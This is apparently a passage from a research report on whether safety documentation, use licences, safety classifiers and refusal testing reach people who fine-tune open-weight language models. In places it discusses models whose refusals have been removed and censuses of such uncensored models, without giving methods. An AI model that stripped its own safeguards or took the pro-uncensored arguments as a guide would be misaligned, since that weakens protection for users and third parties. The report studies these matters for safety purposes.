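| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 132 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 43.2 | 9.1 |

The judge accepted only 147 of the small derivatives' cards and 324 of the Llama 3.1 8B derivatives' cards as documenting safety. General carelessness does not explain this, because people who fine-tuned the 27B model documented their methods twice as often as those who fine-tuned the smallest models, yet fewer than one in ten of them wrote anything about safety.

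Even these figures overstate how many cards describe a safeguard. Han and Takahashi's list of audited models marks safety documentation as "Yes" for both Abliterated, with the note "Refusal removal", and Uncensored, for removing the default refusals. A "Yes" does not require a test result either. Aegis is marked "Yes" although it is one of the least safe models in the audit. However, the keyword filter may have discarded some relevant cards, especially those in other languages, and a small judging model makes mistakes.

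The two studies used different methods and samples, so their results don't show that popular models are about 14 times as likely as small derivatives to have safety documentation. Chae and colleagues searched for words, many of them common, while Han and Takahashi's judge had to find a safety aim or measure. Chae and colleagues also covered the most downloaded models from any developer, while Han and Takahashi covered derivatives of a few chosen models, however rarely downloaded. A fair comparison would have the same judge answer the same question about both sets of model cards.

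There is better evidence that derivatives have less documentation than the models they are based on. Laufer and colleagues found that an original model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model fine-tuned from it. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", probably because the training software had written them. Such a card may list the training settings accurately, but it cannot include results from safety tests that nobody ran.

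### Why developers write so little

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms, most of them fine-tuners. Several doubted that anyone read the sections on risk. One had documented ethical considerations at length and never received a comment on them. Another found that users skipped the model card and asked questions on Discord instead.

Other developers did not know how to measure the risks. One compared bias to sarcasm, which differs between cultures, and preferred to document whatever was easiest to quantify. A developer of storytelling models could find no benchmark for good stories and left benchmark results out of the model card. One team did publish a detailed account of bias and risks, but its company's ethics specialists helped to write it, and most hobbyists have no such colleagues.

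Some developers had reasons to disclose less. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", and another, at a start-up, prioritized efficiency figures over tests for bias and false statements. Some withheld details of their training data because it included copyrighted material. Several worried that describing appropriate uses would make them responsible for misuse, and one team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to avoid liability.

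Responsibility was also unclear. A fine-tuner might assume that a public dataset's biases are already known, or that whoever deploys the model will test it. The upstream developer cannot test a derivative that does not exist yet, and the company that deploys the fine-tuned model may assume the fine-tuner has tested it.

Better tools would help developers who don't know how to test a model, but not those who fear losing customers. The sample is small and limited to the United States and Europe. Tang and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most, so the typical fine-tuner may be even less interested.

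Users do not seem to ask for safety information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Permission to download a model came up in 85 threads. Documentation came up in 43, mostly because people wanted instructions or basic facts. Only four threads concerned bias or content moderation, and the two on moderation were complaints that a model was too strict. People tend to write on a forum when something stops them from working, and a missing safety test rarely does. The threads are therefore weak evidence about what users need, but they help explain why developers hear so little about the risk sections in their documentation.

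### Use policies and the open-source rule

A model card describes a model, an acceptable use policy lists what people must not do with it, and a licence gives them permission to copy, change and share it. A policy has the most legal force when the licence includes it, as Meta's Llama licence does.

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost anything, as long as anyone who passes the model on keeps the licence text and copyright notices. Responsible-AI licences (RAIL) forbid certain uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that almost all such licences restrict discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

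In January 2024, these licences covered 24.0% of the 174,163 models on Hugging Face that had any licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later count, which put the share at 12.1% of almost 650,000, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. If both counts used the same definition, the number of models with use restrictions nearly doubled, from about 42,000 to 79,000, while their share halved.

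Permissive licences are popular partly because of what "open source" means. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of use. Supporters of this rule value the freedom to run software for any purpose, and a licence that bans military use limits that freedom. A developer therefore has to choose between a licence that meets the definition and one that forbids dangerous uses.

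Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy on its website. Neither the Qwen model cards nor the licences mention the policy, so someone who fine-tunes Qwen could read both without learning that it exists. Chae and colleagues left the policy out of their count because of this omission. They also argue that the licence overrides such a policy, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and already lists every condition for redistribution. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models, so including them would have raised the share with a use policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

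Even a careful fine-tuner can misread a model's terms, because they may differ within one model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper about detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, sets out such terms clearly in an appendix. Of the four sizes of Qwen2.5 used in the paper, three have an Apache licence, but the 3-billion-parameter version is for non-commercial use only. Anyone who shares a derivative of Llama 3.1 has to follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and use, while Gemma derivatives come under Google's terms. DeepSeek's distilled models, which DeepSeek trained from other companies' base models, fall under both the MIT licence and the terms of those base models.

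### How the terms get lost

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels in 320,065 pairs of original models and their direct derivatives. The label changed in 15% of cases, mostly from a more restrictive licence to a more permissive one. When Gemma's licence label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's terms for Gemma ban certain uses, such as generating pornography, and require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Someone who finds a Gemma derivative labelled MIT has no reason to suspect that any use is banned.

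The label stayed the same in 85% of cases, and not every change breaks the original terms. Labels therefore seem more likely than written documentation to be kept after fine-tuning, perhaps because they take up one line in the card's header.

The terms are much less visible once a model becomes part of an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, a permissive licence had replaced the model's restrictive terms. Among projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence restricting its use, only 0.4% had a licence of the same kind.

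These figures probably exaggerate the number of violations. A developer can put an MIT licence on an application's code without claiming that the licence covers the model. Many such applications also contain only the model's name and download the weights at run time, so their developers may not be redistributing the model. But people who rely on the application's licence will still not learn about the model's restrictions.

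Even permissive terms often go missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with an MIT, Apache or BSD licence and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used a model with a proper licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. The researchers warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. The omission seldom hurts anyone, but it suggests that use policies may get lost too, because they also depend on each person copying a separate document.

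Some licence labels also omit terms. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes models that generate Kurdish speech and were fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has an MIT licence, but the weights are licensed only for non-commercial use. The Kurdish models and their dataset each have a licence field on Hugging Face, and neither field shows where the weights came from. A local developer who corrects how the models read numbers, or converts the models to run on a phone, cannot be sure that sharing the result is legal. No court has decided whether such changes create a "derivative" under the Creative Commons licence involved.

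Longpre and colleagues found that models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022.

### Who can enforce them

A developer who discovers a licence violation may have a weak legal case. Licences rely mainly on copyright, which in the United States requires a human author, and a court may decide that model weights do not qualify because a training program produced them. Chae and colleagues add that American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a website only links to. Meta makes people accept its terms before they can download Llama, which should strengthen its case against those people. But someone who gets a Llama derivative from another account may never see the terms.

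Most violations of a model's terms of use will go unnoticed because they happen on machines the developers don't control. McDuff and colleagues support use restrictions but say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". They suggest marking models or their outputs so that developers can trace them, and giving the public a way to report violations. Tracing could establish which model someone used, but not whether the use was forbidden.

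The hub that hosts a model has more practical power. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a restriction on political use in the licence of an upstream project. The restriction still applied after fine-tuning, but enforcing it depended on a complaint and on the hub's willingness to act, and Hugging Face could remove only the copy on its own site. Such restrictions can also suppress political satire as well as dangerous uses.

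## Measuring how far safety tools and norms have spread

Whether open safety work reaches fine-tuners depends partly on whether "reach" means downloading a tool or using it. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a safety classifier from Hugging Face, but it protects nobody until someone places it between a model and its users. Reports of a tool's success usually cite downloads, because Hugging Face publishes them. It is much harder to find out how many models and applications behave differently because of the tool.

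### Four levels of spread

The spread of a safety tool has four levels: the tool is available, people download it, they use it in the models or applications they publish, and it keeps working after someone modifies those models. The table lists the evidence needed to show each level and the weaker evidence often used instead.

| Level | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence people often cite |
|---|---|---|
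| Available | A release that the intended users can run, under terms that allow their use | An announcement |
| Downloaded | The number of different people or organisations that fetched it | The total number of requests |
| Used | Published models or running applications whose behaviour depends on it | Downloads, stars, a mention in a model card |
| Works after modification | The same test before and after fine-tuning, merging or compression | The original developer's test results |

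Even a safety tool with a permissive licence can need more memory than a user has. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the classifier's page in the catalogue of a desktop app for running models, lists a minimum of 12 gigabytes of memory for the smaller version and up to 65 for the larger. The main model needs memory too, so a hobbyist whose laptop can barely hold one model cannot run the classifier alongside it.

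People who download a classifier may only want to try it, so it counts as used here when their software runs it on real conversations and acts on its output. Similarly, a benchmark counts as used when developers run it on the finished model early enough to change or cancel the release.

Showing that a safeguard survives modification requires testing the modified model. Han and Takahashi's audit is the closest example so far, but its models were hand-picked, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many derivatives across the hub still refuse harmful requests.

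Norms spread through similar levels. For fine-tuners to adopt the norm of repeating safety tests after fine-tuning, someone has to publish the advice in a form they can follow, and they have to read it and run the tests. The norm survives modification only if the next person who fine-tunes the derivative runs the tests again.

The second level doesn't apply to safeguards built into pretraining, because fine-tuners inherit them without downloading anything extra. A simple count of use would include everyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss as a user of OpenAI's data filter, even though the filter left no clear gap in the model's knowledge of biology.

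### What the common indicators count

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files as a download. It chooses these files for each type of model, and the default is a short settings file. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents, so a program that only checks whether its copy is up to date can add to the count. The standard figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so a server that loads a classifier a thousand times counts as much as a thousand people who each load it once.

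Much of this download traffic comes from software running unattended. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose automated tests download a small Meta model that hardly anyone still uses. Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report* that such tests and bots inflate the counts of small models most. This affects safety classifiers, many of which are small. Counts can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and copy it to all its servers without contacting the hub again.

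Lambert and Brand still find that downloads follow the same broad trends as other data on use. This supports using downloads to compare countries or large model families, but gives less support for using them to judge a single developer. They also studied OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Among the ten most used open models there each month, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Yet people and machines downloaded Meta's Llama models from Hugging Face about 152 million times between September 2025 and March 2026. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users unrepresentative, which may explain some of the gap. Estimates of whether people use a particular classifier have to allow for errors of this size.

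The counts may also change after the fact. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users found that some all-time totals had fallen overnight, which a true running total cannot do. One reply suggested Hugging Face might have corrected or filtered its data, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

Likes on the hub are harder to inflate by accident than downloads, because a user has to log in and click a button. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 between models' rankings by likes and by downloads, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The two indicators measure different things, and neither measures use. A like may come from someone who never ran the model, and so may a star on GitHub.

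The opposite mistake is to treat silence as proof that a fine-tuner did nothing. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models on the hub had a model card at all, and half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words. A fine-tuner may test a model carefully and write nothing. If everyone who mentions a safety measure really took one, then

true share = documented share ÷ share of careful fine-tuners who document it.

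Han and Takahashi found safety documentation for 5.5% of the small derivatives they collected. If nine in ten fine-tuners who do safety work document it, the true share who do such work is about 6%. If only one in four documents it, the share is 22%. Model cards alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer, because fine-tuners who wrote nothing about safety may still have worked on it.

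### An image classifier with 90.5 million downloads a month

The highest download count cited for an open safety tool is for an image classifier from Falcons AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that it had 90.5 million monthly downloads in December 2025, the second most of any model on Hugging Face. They cite this as evidence that builders need safety models. If downloads reflected actual use, open safety tools would already be among the most widely used AI models in the world.

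The model card for Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection* describes a classifier for filtering explicit images, trained on about 80,000 pictures to label images "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). It cannot read prompts or answers, so it cannot protect a text-only language model.

The count, about 90 million downloads a month, is also too large to be a count of people. Even if all 18 million of the hub's users had downloaded the classifier, each would have had to do so five times in a month to reach that total. A single business could produce the same number if its website received three million pictures a day and its software contacted the hub before checking each one.

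The stricter count by Longpre and colleagues, which excludes repeat downloads on the same day, gives another reason for doubt. The total was 2.2 billion downloads over more than five years, and one month of the classifier's reported downloads would equal 4% of that. The classifier is not among the ten most downloaded models in their all-time ranking, although that ranking disadvantages older models by ignoring downloads more than a year after a model's creation.

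The download count has also been very unstable. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) reported 50.8 million downloads in the 28 days to 14 February 2025. By June 2026, the model's page showed 6,164,908, a fall of 93% from the December figure. The fall probably happened because a few large automated users changed their software or Hugging Face changed what it counted, since nine out of ten developers are unlikely to have stopped screening images within six months. A company that began storing the classifier on its own servers would disappear from the count even if it screened as many images as before.

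Repeated downloads are some evidence of use, though weak. Someone who is curious downloads a model once, while a machine that loads it all day is probably running it or testing software that does. romulasry (2026), who runs a website built with the publishing software Drupal, described using the classifier to stop people from uploading "bad images" and asked for help with an error. This is one anecdote, but the classifier suits website owners, who have an obvious problem with explicit uploads and need only a few lines of code to run it.

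The 90.5 million downloads therefore show that some operators, possibly very few, were screening a great many images. They do not show how many developers did so, and they provide almost no information about people who fine-tune language models. A fine-tuner might use the classifier to clean a set of training images, but the download count does not separate fine-tuners' downloads from those of website owners.

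### Comparing text classifiers with the models they protect

For language models, a more relevant comparison is between a classifier's downloads and those of the model it is supposed to guard. Both counts should come from the same day because they change so much. OpenAI's page on the hub listed gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard together in April 2026. The nearest equivalent for Llama Guard is *Llama 3.1 Models*, a list by the hosting company Featherless that includes the version 3 classifier and the Llama model of the same size. The last column gives the number of main model downloads the hub recorded for each classifier download.

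| Pair | Classifier, per month | Main model, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and gpt-oss-20b | 42,900 | 7,350,000 | 171 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B and gpt-oss-120b | 50,400 | 4,340,000 | 86 |
| Both OpenAI pairs together | 93,300 | 11,690,000 | 125 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45,000 | 6,200,000 | 138 |

The Llama row is only a rough guide. Featherless lists 572,000 downloads for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but the model's page on the hub, Meta's *Llama-3.1-8B*, showed 1,566,554 in July 2026. Featherless's list may be out of date, and it omits the newer Llama Guard 4.

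In both families, the hub records over a hundred downloads of the main model for each download of its classifier. If the usual software for running gpt-oss also fetched its classifier from the hub by default, the two counts would be much closer. Most people and machines that download the model evidently do not fetch this classifier with it, so an operator who wants it has to decide separately to get it.

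The ratio of 1 classifier download to 125 gpt-oss downloads doesn't show what share of operators use a classifier. Suppose 100 companies run gpt-oss and screen every conversation. Each downloads the classifier once and keeps a copy, while its automated tests download gpt-oss 125 times. The ratio is 1 to 125, even though every company uses the classifier. The ratio would be the same if none of the companies screened anything and one researcher downloaded the classifier 100 times for an experiment.

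The main model's download count also includes people who will never need a classifier for other users, such as someone who chats with gpt-oss alone on a laptop. Many downloads come from people who do not fine-tune. The ratio would be more informative if it covered only accounts that had published a derivative or an application, but the public counts do not list those accounts separately.

Some classifier downloads are for purposes other than guarding a language model. OpenAI lists labelling online content as an intended use of gpt-oss-safeguard, alongside filtering a model's inputs and outputs. At the hackathon that Chang and colleagues describe, one team built a tool to help moderators handle users' appeals. A social media company could download the classifier to check posts written by people without ever running gpt-oss.

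An operator can also protect gpt-oss with another company's classifier, or use a classifier without downloading it. Cloudflare hosts Llama Guard as *llama-guard-3-8b* for $0.484 per million input tokens, and a business that sends all its conversations there might not appear in the hub's count. LM Studio's catalogue recorded another 6,700 downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard by December 2025. These routes could add many users, but the main models also have hosted versions and appear in other catalogues, so a complete count could raise or lower the ratio.

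The ratio also depends on the indicator used. On the same OpenAI page, the two classifiers had 286 likes combined and the two main models had about 8,990, a ratio of 1 to 31 instead of 1 to 125. The classifiers are far behind on both indicators, but the ratio is about four times smaller when measured by likes.

The date of a download count matters even more, because monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 50,400 in April to 5,595 in August. Dividing the main model's April count by the classifier's August count would give a ratio of 776, nine times the true ratio for April. Llama Guard 3 8B had 114,000 monthly downloads in a January 2025 copy of *llama*, a list by the hub user 5OUNDWAVE5. Some of its later decline may reflect a move to newer classifiers. Downloads also vary widely between versions. A June 2026 Hugging Face hub listing showed 2,490 monthly downloads for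 the Llama Guard 3 version that reads images and nine for a compressed version with 1 billion parameters. The compressed version should suit hobbyists with modest hardware, so its low count suggests that making a classifier small is not enough to get people to download it.

### Counting use more directly

OpenAI may be able to produce a much better figure than the public ratio. Hugging Face sells large publishers a record of individual requests for their models, with a code in place of each logged-in user's identity. If a user has the same code for every model, OpenAI could count how many accounts downloaded gpt-oss and how many of those also downloaded the classifier. It could exclude automated tests by checking which software made each request. The figure would then count users instead of requests, though it would still only cover downloads, and people who were not logged in would be harder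 to count.

Researchers can survey fine-tuners or examine public code to find out what people do after downloading. A survey should start from a random sample of accounts that have published derivatives. Asking the 75 people who attended the gpt-oss-safeguard hackathon would overstate classifier use, because they came to work on safety. Even a random sample can mislead if few people reply. Suppose researchers write to 400 fine-tuners, 100 answer, and 20 of those say they tested their model's refusals. The share is 20% among those who answered, but among all 400 it could be anywhere from 5%, if nobody else ran a test, to 80%, if everybody else did.

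Respondents may also exaggerate, so the survey should ask for checkable details, such as the name of the test, its result and the date. For a classifier, researchers could ask what the application does with a flagged message. An operator who only records the classifier's results has adopted it for monitoring, but users still see the harmful answers.

Two censuses of models with missing or removed safeguards show that researchers can count use across thousands of public projects. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, 8,164 repackaged copies and 1,643 related applications. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes models that never had safeguards, and found 11,598 models, of which 25 had over a million downloads each. Applications multiplied when the models became easier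 to install, months before uploads surged.

This timing does not prove that easier installation caused the growth, but it is a good reason not to judge either movement by how much it publishes. A hundred new safety classifiers could have little effect if each took an afternoon to set up.

A scan for safety classifiers could work much like the 10a Labs study, which searched GitHub for model names and related terms, classified the results and kept only applications. For classifiers, researchers would also need to read the code. A project that names Llama Guard in its instructions may never run it, and one that includes the code to run it may not act on its output or may leave it off by default. The 10a Labs total has this weakness because it includes projects that only recommend one of the models. A scan should also record which main model, if any, each classifier guards, to separate moderation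 of people's posts from protection of a language model.

Public code leaves out most companies' products. Lin and colleagues partly got around this by identifying the language models behind web applications listed in directories of AI tools. Detecting a classifier from outside is harder, because either the classifier or the main model could cause a refusal. Researchers could ask the operator, or compare the application's answers with those of the same model running alone. If the application blocks many requests that the model would answer, it probably has an additional safeguard.

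Any such study has to decide which models to count. Lambert and Brand's count of derivatives excludes compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads. Those rules make sense for measuring how many people adapt a model, but a study of safety might need to include compressed copies because many users run them. Lambert and Brand's data also contain a jump in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam. Counting that spam as real work would make the average fine-tuner look careless.

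It would be best to draw two samples of derivatives, one in which every model has an equal chance and one in which popular models have a greater chance. The first describes what fine-tuners do, and the second describes which models users are likely to encounter. The second sample need not be large, because 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads in the study by Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, probably by mistake. Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, which produced the list of 2,875.

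### Typical fine-tuners and the least careful few

If a good study found that 90% of applications built on open models used a working safety classifier, the conclusions we could draw would depend on the kind of harm.

Accidents happen when people use a model in good faith and it gives them dangerous advice, insults them or reveals private data. If applications have similar numbers of users and similar risks, the share of accidents that remains is

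1 − (share of applications with the safeguard × share of accidents it prevents).

If 90% of people who fine-tune models use a classifier that prevents 80% of accidents, 28% of accidents remain. Raising adoption to 99% would cut that to about 21%, while keeping adoption at 90% and improving the classifier to prevent 90% of accidents would cut it to 19%. Once most people use a tool, improving it can help more than reaching the last few who don't. When adoption is low, raising it matters more. At 10% adoption, the same improvement to the classifier would prevent only one more accident in every hundred.

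High adoption of a safeguard would address much of the risk of accidents, provided the safeguard still worked in the modified models. The average adoption rate should give more weight to applications with more users. If ten large companies serve half of all users, persuading those ten matters as much as persuading everyone else. A hobbyist's derivative with three downloads may cause hardly any accidents even if it has no safeguards.

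Some deliberate harms follow a different pattern because the attacker chooses the model. If 1,000 fine-tuners each published a model capable of helping with a serious attack, and 99% of them kept strong safeguards, ten would not, and the attacker would need only one. An attacker with some skill does not need a careless fine-tuner, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals or leave out the classifier.

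High adoption would therefore tell us very little about the risk of this sort of attack. That risk would depend more on what the least protected capable model knows and how difficult it is to run. Filtering the pretraining data can help, but if one upstream developer releases an equally capable model without filtering its data, an attacker can start from that model.

Some deliberate misuse is casual. Someone who asks a shopping site's chatbot for help with a threatening message may give up when it refuses, and many people would not install another model to get an answer. Widespread use of classifiers should reduce this kind of misuse almost as much as it reduces accidents. Fraud and harassment probably fall between casual and determined misuse. A committed fraudster can find an unprotected model, but the total harm also depends on how many people find it easy to try. The link between easy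 installation and the growth of applications suggests that effort matters to developers, though criminals may behave differently.

Accidents and deliberate harms need different measurements. For accidents, researchers need a representative sample of models and an average weighted by the number of users. For the most serious deliberate harms, they need to look for the worst case among capable models and record how soon after a release a version without safeguards appears, how much it can do and how much skill it takes to run. A thousand customer service bots with good safeguards would improve the average but wouldn't change any of these worst-case measurements.

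## Bringing safety practice to fine-tuners who do not seek it

### Why fine-tuners leave safety work out

Nobody has asked a representative sample of fine-tuners why they skip safety work, so it is unclear how common each reason is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggests that most well-intentioned developers do not know their fine-tuned model has become less safe. This is a judgement rather than a survey result, but it is plausible because the damage does not show up in the accuracy score that a fine-tuner normally checks.

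Other developers know that models can misbehave but not how to test for it. One academic told Tang and colleagues that the people who build models "don't really know where to start". Testing also takes time and computing power, and developers put more of both into it when somebody asks for the results. One start-up developer in the same study tested models thoroughly when a customer wanted proof that the models worked for a critical task, but relied on standard benchmarks for models the company published openly.

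Users of open models rarely ask for safety tests. In the Hugging Face discussions that Liu and colleagues classified, users brought up running a model from code 61 times and deploying one 60 times, far more often than they asked for safety tests.

Some fine-tuners object to refusals on principle. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts and comments from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run and adapt open models on their own computers. Members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and wanted to set their own standards. They also saw little risk in letting everyone fine-tune freely, because they thought bad actors would exist whether or not open models did. The study sampled the most discussed threads, so its findings may describe committed members better than people who fine-tune a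 model once for work.

Which measures might help depends on why a fine-tuner does not seek out safety practices. Someone who has never heard of the safety risks may welcome an automatic warning, and someone short of time may accept a test that runs automatically. Someone who objects on principle to models refusing requests will probably switch both off.

### The dispute over refusals

Developers who publish models with few refusals argue that each refusal expresses a company's values, which the company should not impose on everyone. Nous Research, which made its Hermes 3 models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, complains that closed models express "an authority's form of morality". Cognitive Computations makes a more practical objection in its model card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, saying that commercial alignment is "one-size-fits all, not tailored to the application". The developers also compare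 their model to a knife or a car, whose owner is responsible for how they use it.

There is good evidence that models' refusals reflect more than the harm an answer could do. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from different parts of the world in the six official languages of the United Nations, and found that what they declined to discuss varied with the model, the language and the geopolitical context. The companies that train models also cannot foresee every legitimate use. A horror writer and a moderator collecting examples of abuse both need text that a general-purpose model may refuse to produce. If they run the model privately and accept responsibility for the results, it is hard to see why the company's judgement should override theirs.

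This is a good argument for letting people choose, but many fine-tuners remove a model's refusals without meaning to. A company that trains a model on telecom questions has not decided that the model should help with crimes. Anyone who believes owners should set the rules has reason to want such changes measured and disclosed. The Dolphin card gives owners little information about them, since its evaluation section is marked "TBD" and the only results on the page are for general ability.

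The owner and the user are also often different people. In *Dolphin*, the card for an earlier model in the series, Hartford advises people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering the model as a service. An operator who followed this advice would do much of what safety researchers recommend. A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard would suit someone who shares Hartford's view, because it applies the operator's own policy.

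The comparison with a knife also leaves out the people a model's owner might harm. Someone who receives a threatening message or loses money to a fraudster had no say in what the model would refuse. Holding the owner responsible helps the victim only if somebody can identify the owner, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. The members of r/LocalLLaMA are right that a determined criminal can find another tool, but a refusal may still stop someone who acts on impulse.

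Removing refusals is a value judgement too. Nous, which developed the later model *Hermes 4 14B*, created a benchmark that measures how willing a model is to help with requests that other models commonly refuse. It describes a high score as "conforming to your values". But if a school wants its chatbot to refuse those requests, a chatbot that conforms to the school's values would score badly.

In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford concedes that both sides have a point but maintains that the case for uncensored models is stronger. That case is convincing for fiction, political topics and adults who use a model privately, but it is a poor reason to skip testing or to offer strangers a product without safeguards.

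### Recruiting people into research

One way to spread safety practice is to bring more people into the communities that already follow it. EleutherAI tried this in August 2025 with its Summer of Open AI Research, an online programme for people with little or no research experience. The idea came from a Discord conversation about newcomers who wanted to contribute but had no easy way to start. The organisers had no budget and expected about 100 applications. According to EleutherAI, they received more than 500, accepted 142 people and had 99 active participants at the end. Two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week.

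Keeping 70% of the participants is a good result for an unpaid online programme. Several said it helped them find a job or a place on another research programme. But little of the published work concerned safety. EleutherAI lists four workshop papers from 2025, and only one is close to safety. It is about a guardrail against hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The other three are about continuing piano music, compressing audio, and how image models understand space.

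The table shows how many second-year projects the organisers placed in each category and the maximum number of participants those projects could take. The figures come from the project list in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*.

| Category | Projects | Maximum places |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 9 | 35 |
| Safety | 3 | 15 |
| Applications | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 16 | 71 |

About a fifth of the projects and places were in the safety category, as was one of the three papers listed for 2026. Including interpretability would raise the share. Some interpretability projects bear on safety, such as one on models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason, but others apply interpretability to images of galaxies.

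MATS, a research programme dedicated to AI safety, supported 98 fellows in summer 2025, about as many as finished EleutherAI's programme. The MATS fellows worked with 57 mentors for ten weeks on alignment, transparency and security. MATS produces safety research more directly, but EleutherAI's programme can prepare people for it, and one 2025 participant later became a MATS fellow.

Neither programme is designed to reach ordinary fine-tuners. Last summer, people uploaded about 200 new derivatives of Qwen models every day, roughly twice the number of participants who finished EleutherAI's programme. Applicants also have to be interested in research already. The 2026 project most relevant to fine-tuners is a search for an efficient way to choose prompts that stop a model from picking up bad habits, such as flattery, during fine-tuning. If it succeeds, its main benefit will come from other people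 using the method, perhaps without knowing where it came from.

Informal pressure from other hobbyists might reach more people. Lee and colleagues found that r/LocalLLaMA members often pointed out when someone had published a model or tool without proper tests. The creators usually responded by running new tests or releasing a better version, and members thanked people who did unglamorous work such as comparing compressed models. The community already expects evidence of quality. Members would probably resist demands that models refuse more often, but they have good reason to want a test of how often a model refuses harmless requests. Someone who runs that test could easily add harmful requests to it.

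### Building checks into hubs and training software

Default safety measures, which apply unless somebody changes them, would not require fine-tuners to know about the problem in advance. A hub could test every new derivative and show the result on the model's page. Training software could add safety examples to the user's data, or compare the model's refusals before and after training. A model registry, a catalogue from which other software downloads models, could offer a classifier along with each chatbot.

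The best evidence for defaults comes from how people behave in related situations. Tang and colleagues found that some developers write only what the hosting platform requires. One developer chose a bias test because it was easy to add to existing code and other people already used it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* attributes the popularity of one model family, used in 30% of the applications it counted, mainly to the family's default place in a registry. A default place could also make models with safeguards more popular. These findings are observational, however, and an experiment that switched on a safety check for a random half of a library's users would provide much better evidence.

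Cost is probably not a serious obstacle for a hub. Suppose it gave each of 200 new derivatives a day 440 harmful requests and 440 harmless ones. At 300 tokens per answer, that would come to

200 × 880 × 300 = 52.8 million tokens a day.

A graphics processor generating 2,000 tokens a second, a modest rate for a small model answering many requests at once, would need a little over seven hours. Large models, repeated runs and a second model to judge the answers could multiply the computing needed several times, but a company the size of Hugging Face could still afford it.

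A badly chosen default could give false reassurance. Wang and colleagues point out that the obvious check, scanning the training data for harmful text, misses the harmless examples that weaken refusals. A fine-tuner who saw "no harmful data found" might then skip the test that would have revealed the damage.

Mixing in safety examples is more promising, though the choice of examples matters. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and added examples from three public safety datasets. In all three models, the examples it classed as hard gave better protection than the easy ones. A library that picked examples at random would therefore offer less protection than it could. Any library that adds safety examples would also have to test whether they make the model refuse harmless requests, because users who find a model irritating will look for the setting that turns the protection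 off.

Public scores could also lead fine-tuners to game a fixed set of safety questions, as some gamed the Open LLM Leaderboard. A hub could make this harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly.

The organisation that wants to use a derivative can also run the check. Han and Takahashi describe a company that has downloaded someone else's model with an incomplete account of its training and must decide whether to deploy, block or patch it. A company that routinely tests every model it downloads does not need the fine-tuner's cooperation. Such testing protects only the company's own users, but it might give fine-tuners who want commercial users a reason to test their models first.

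### Shared standards

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a Linux Foundation project that brings together cloud, security and software companies, among others. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August the alliance introduced "SAFE guidelines" and open tools for securing AI agents. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) as a proposal for a confidential system in which organisations report AI incidents and near misses. The system would warn affected parties and turn recurring failures into shared protective measures. The alliance is still asking for comments on the proposal.

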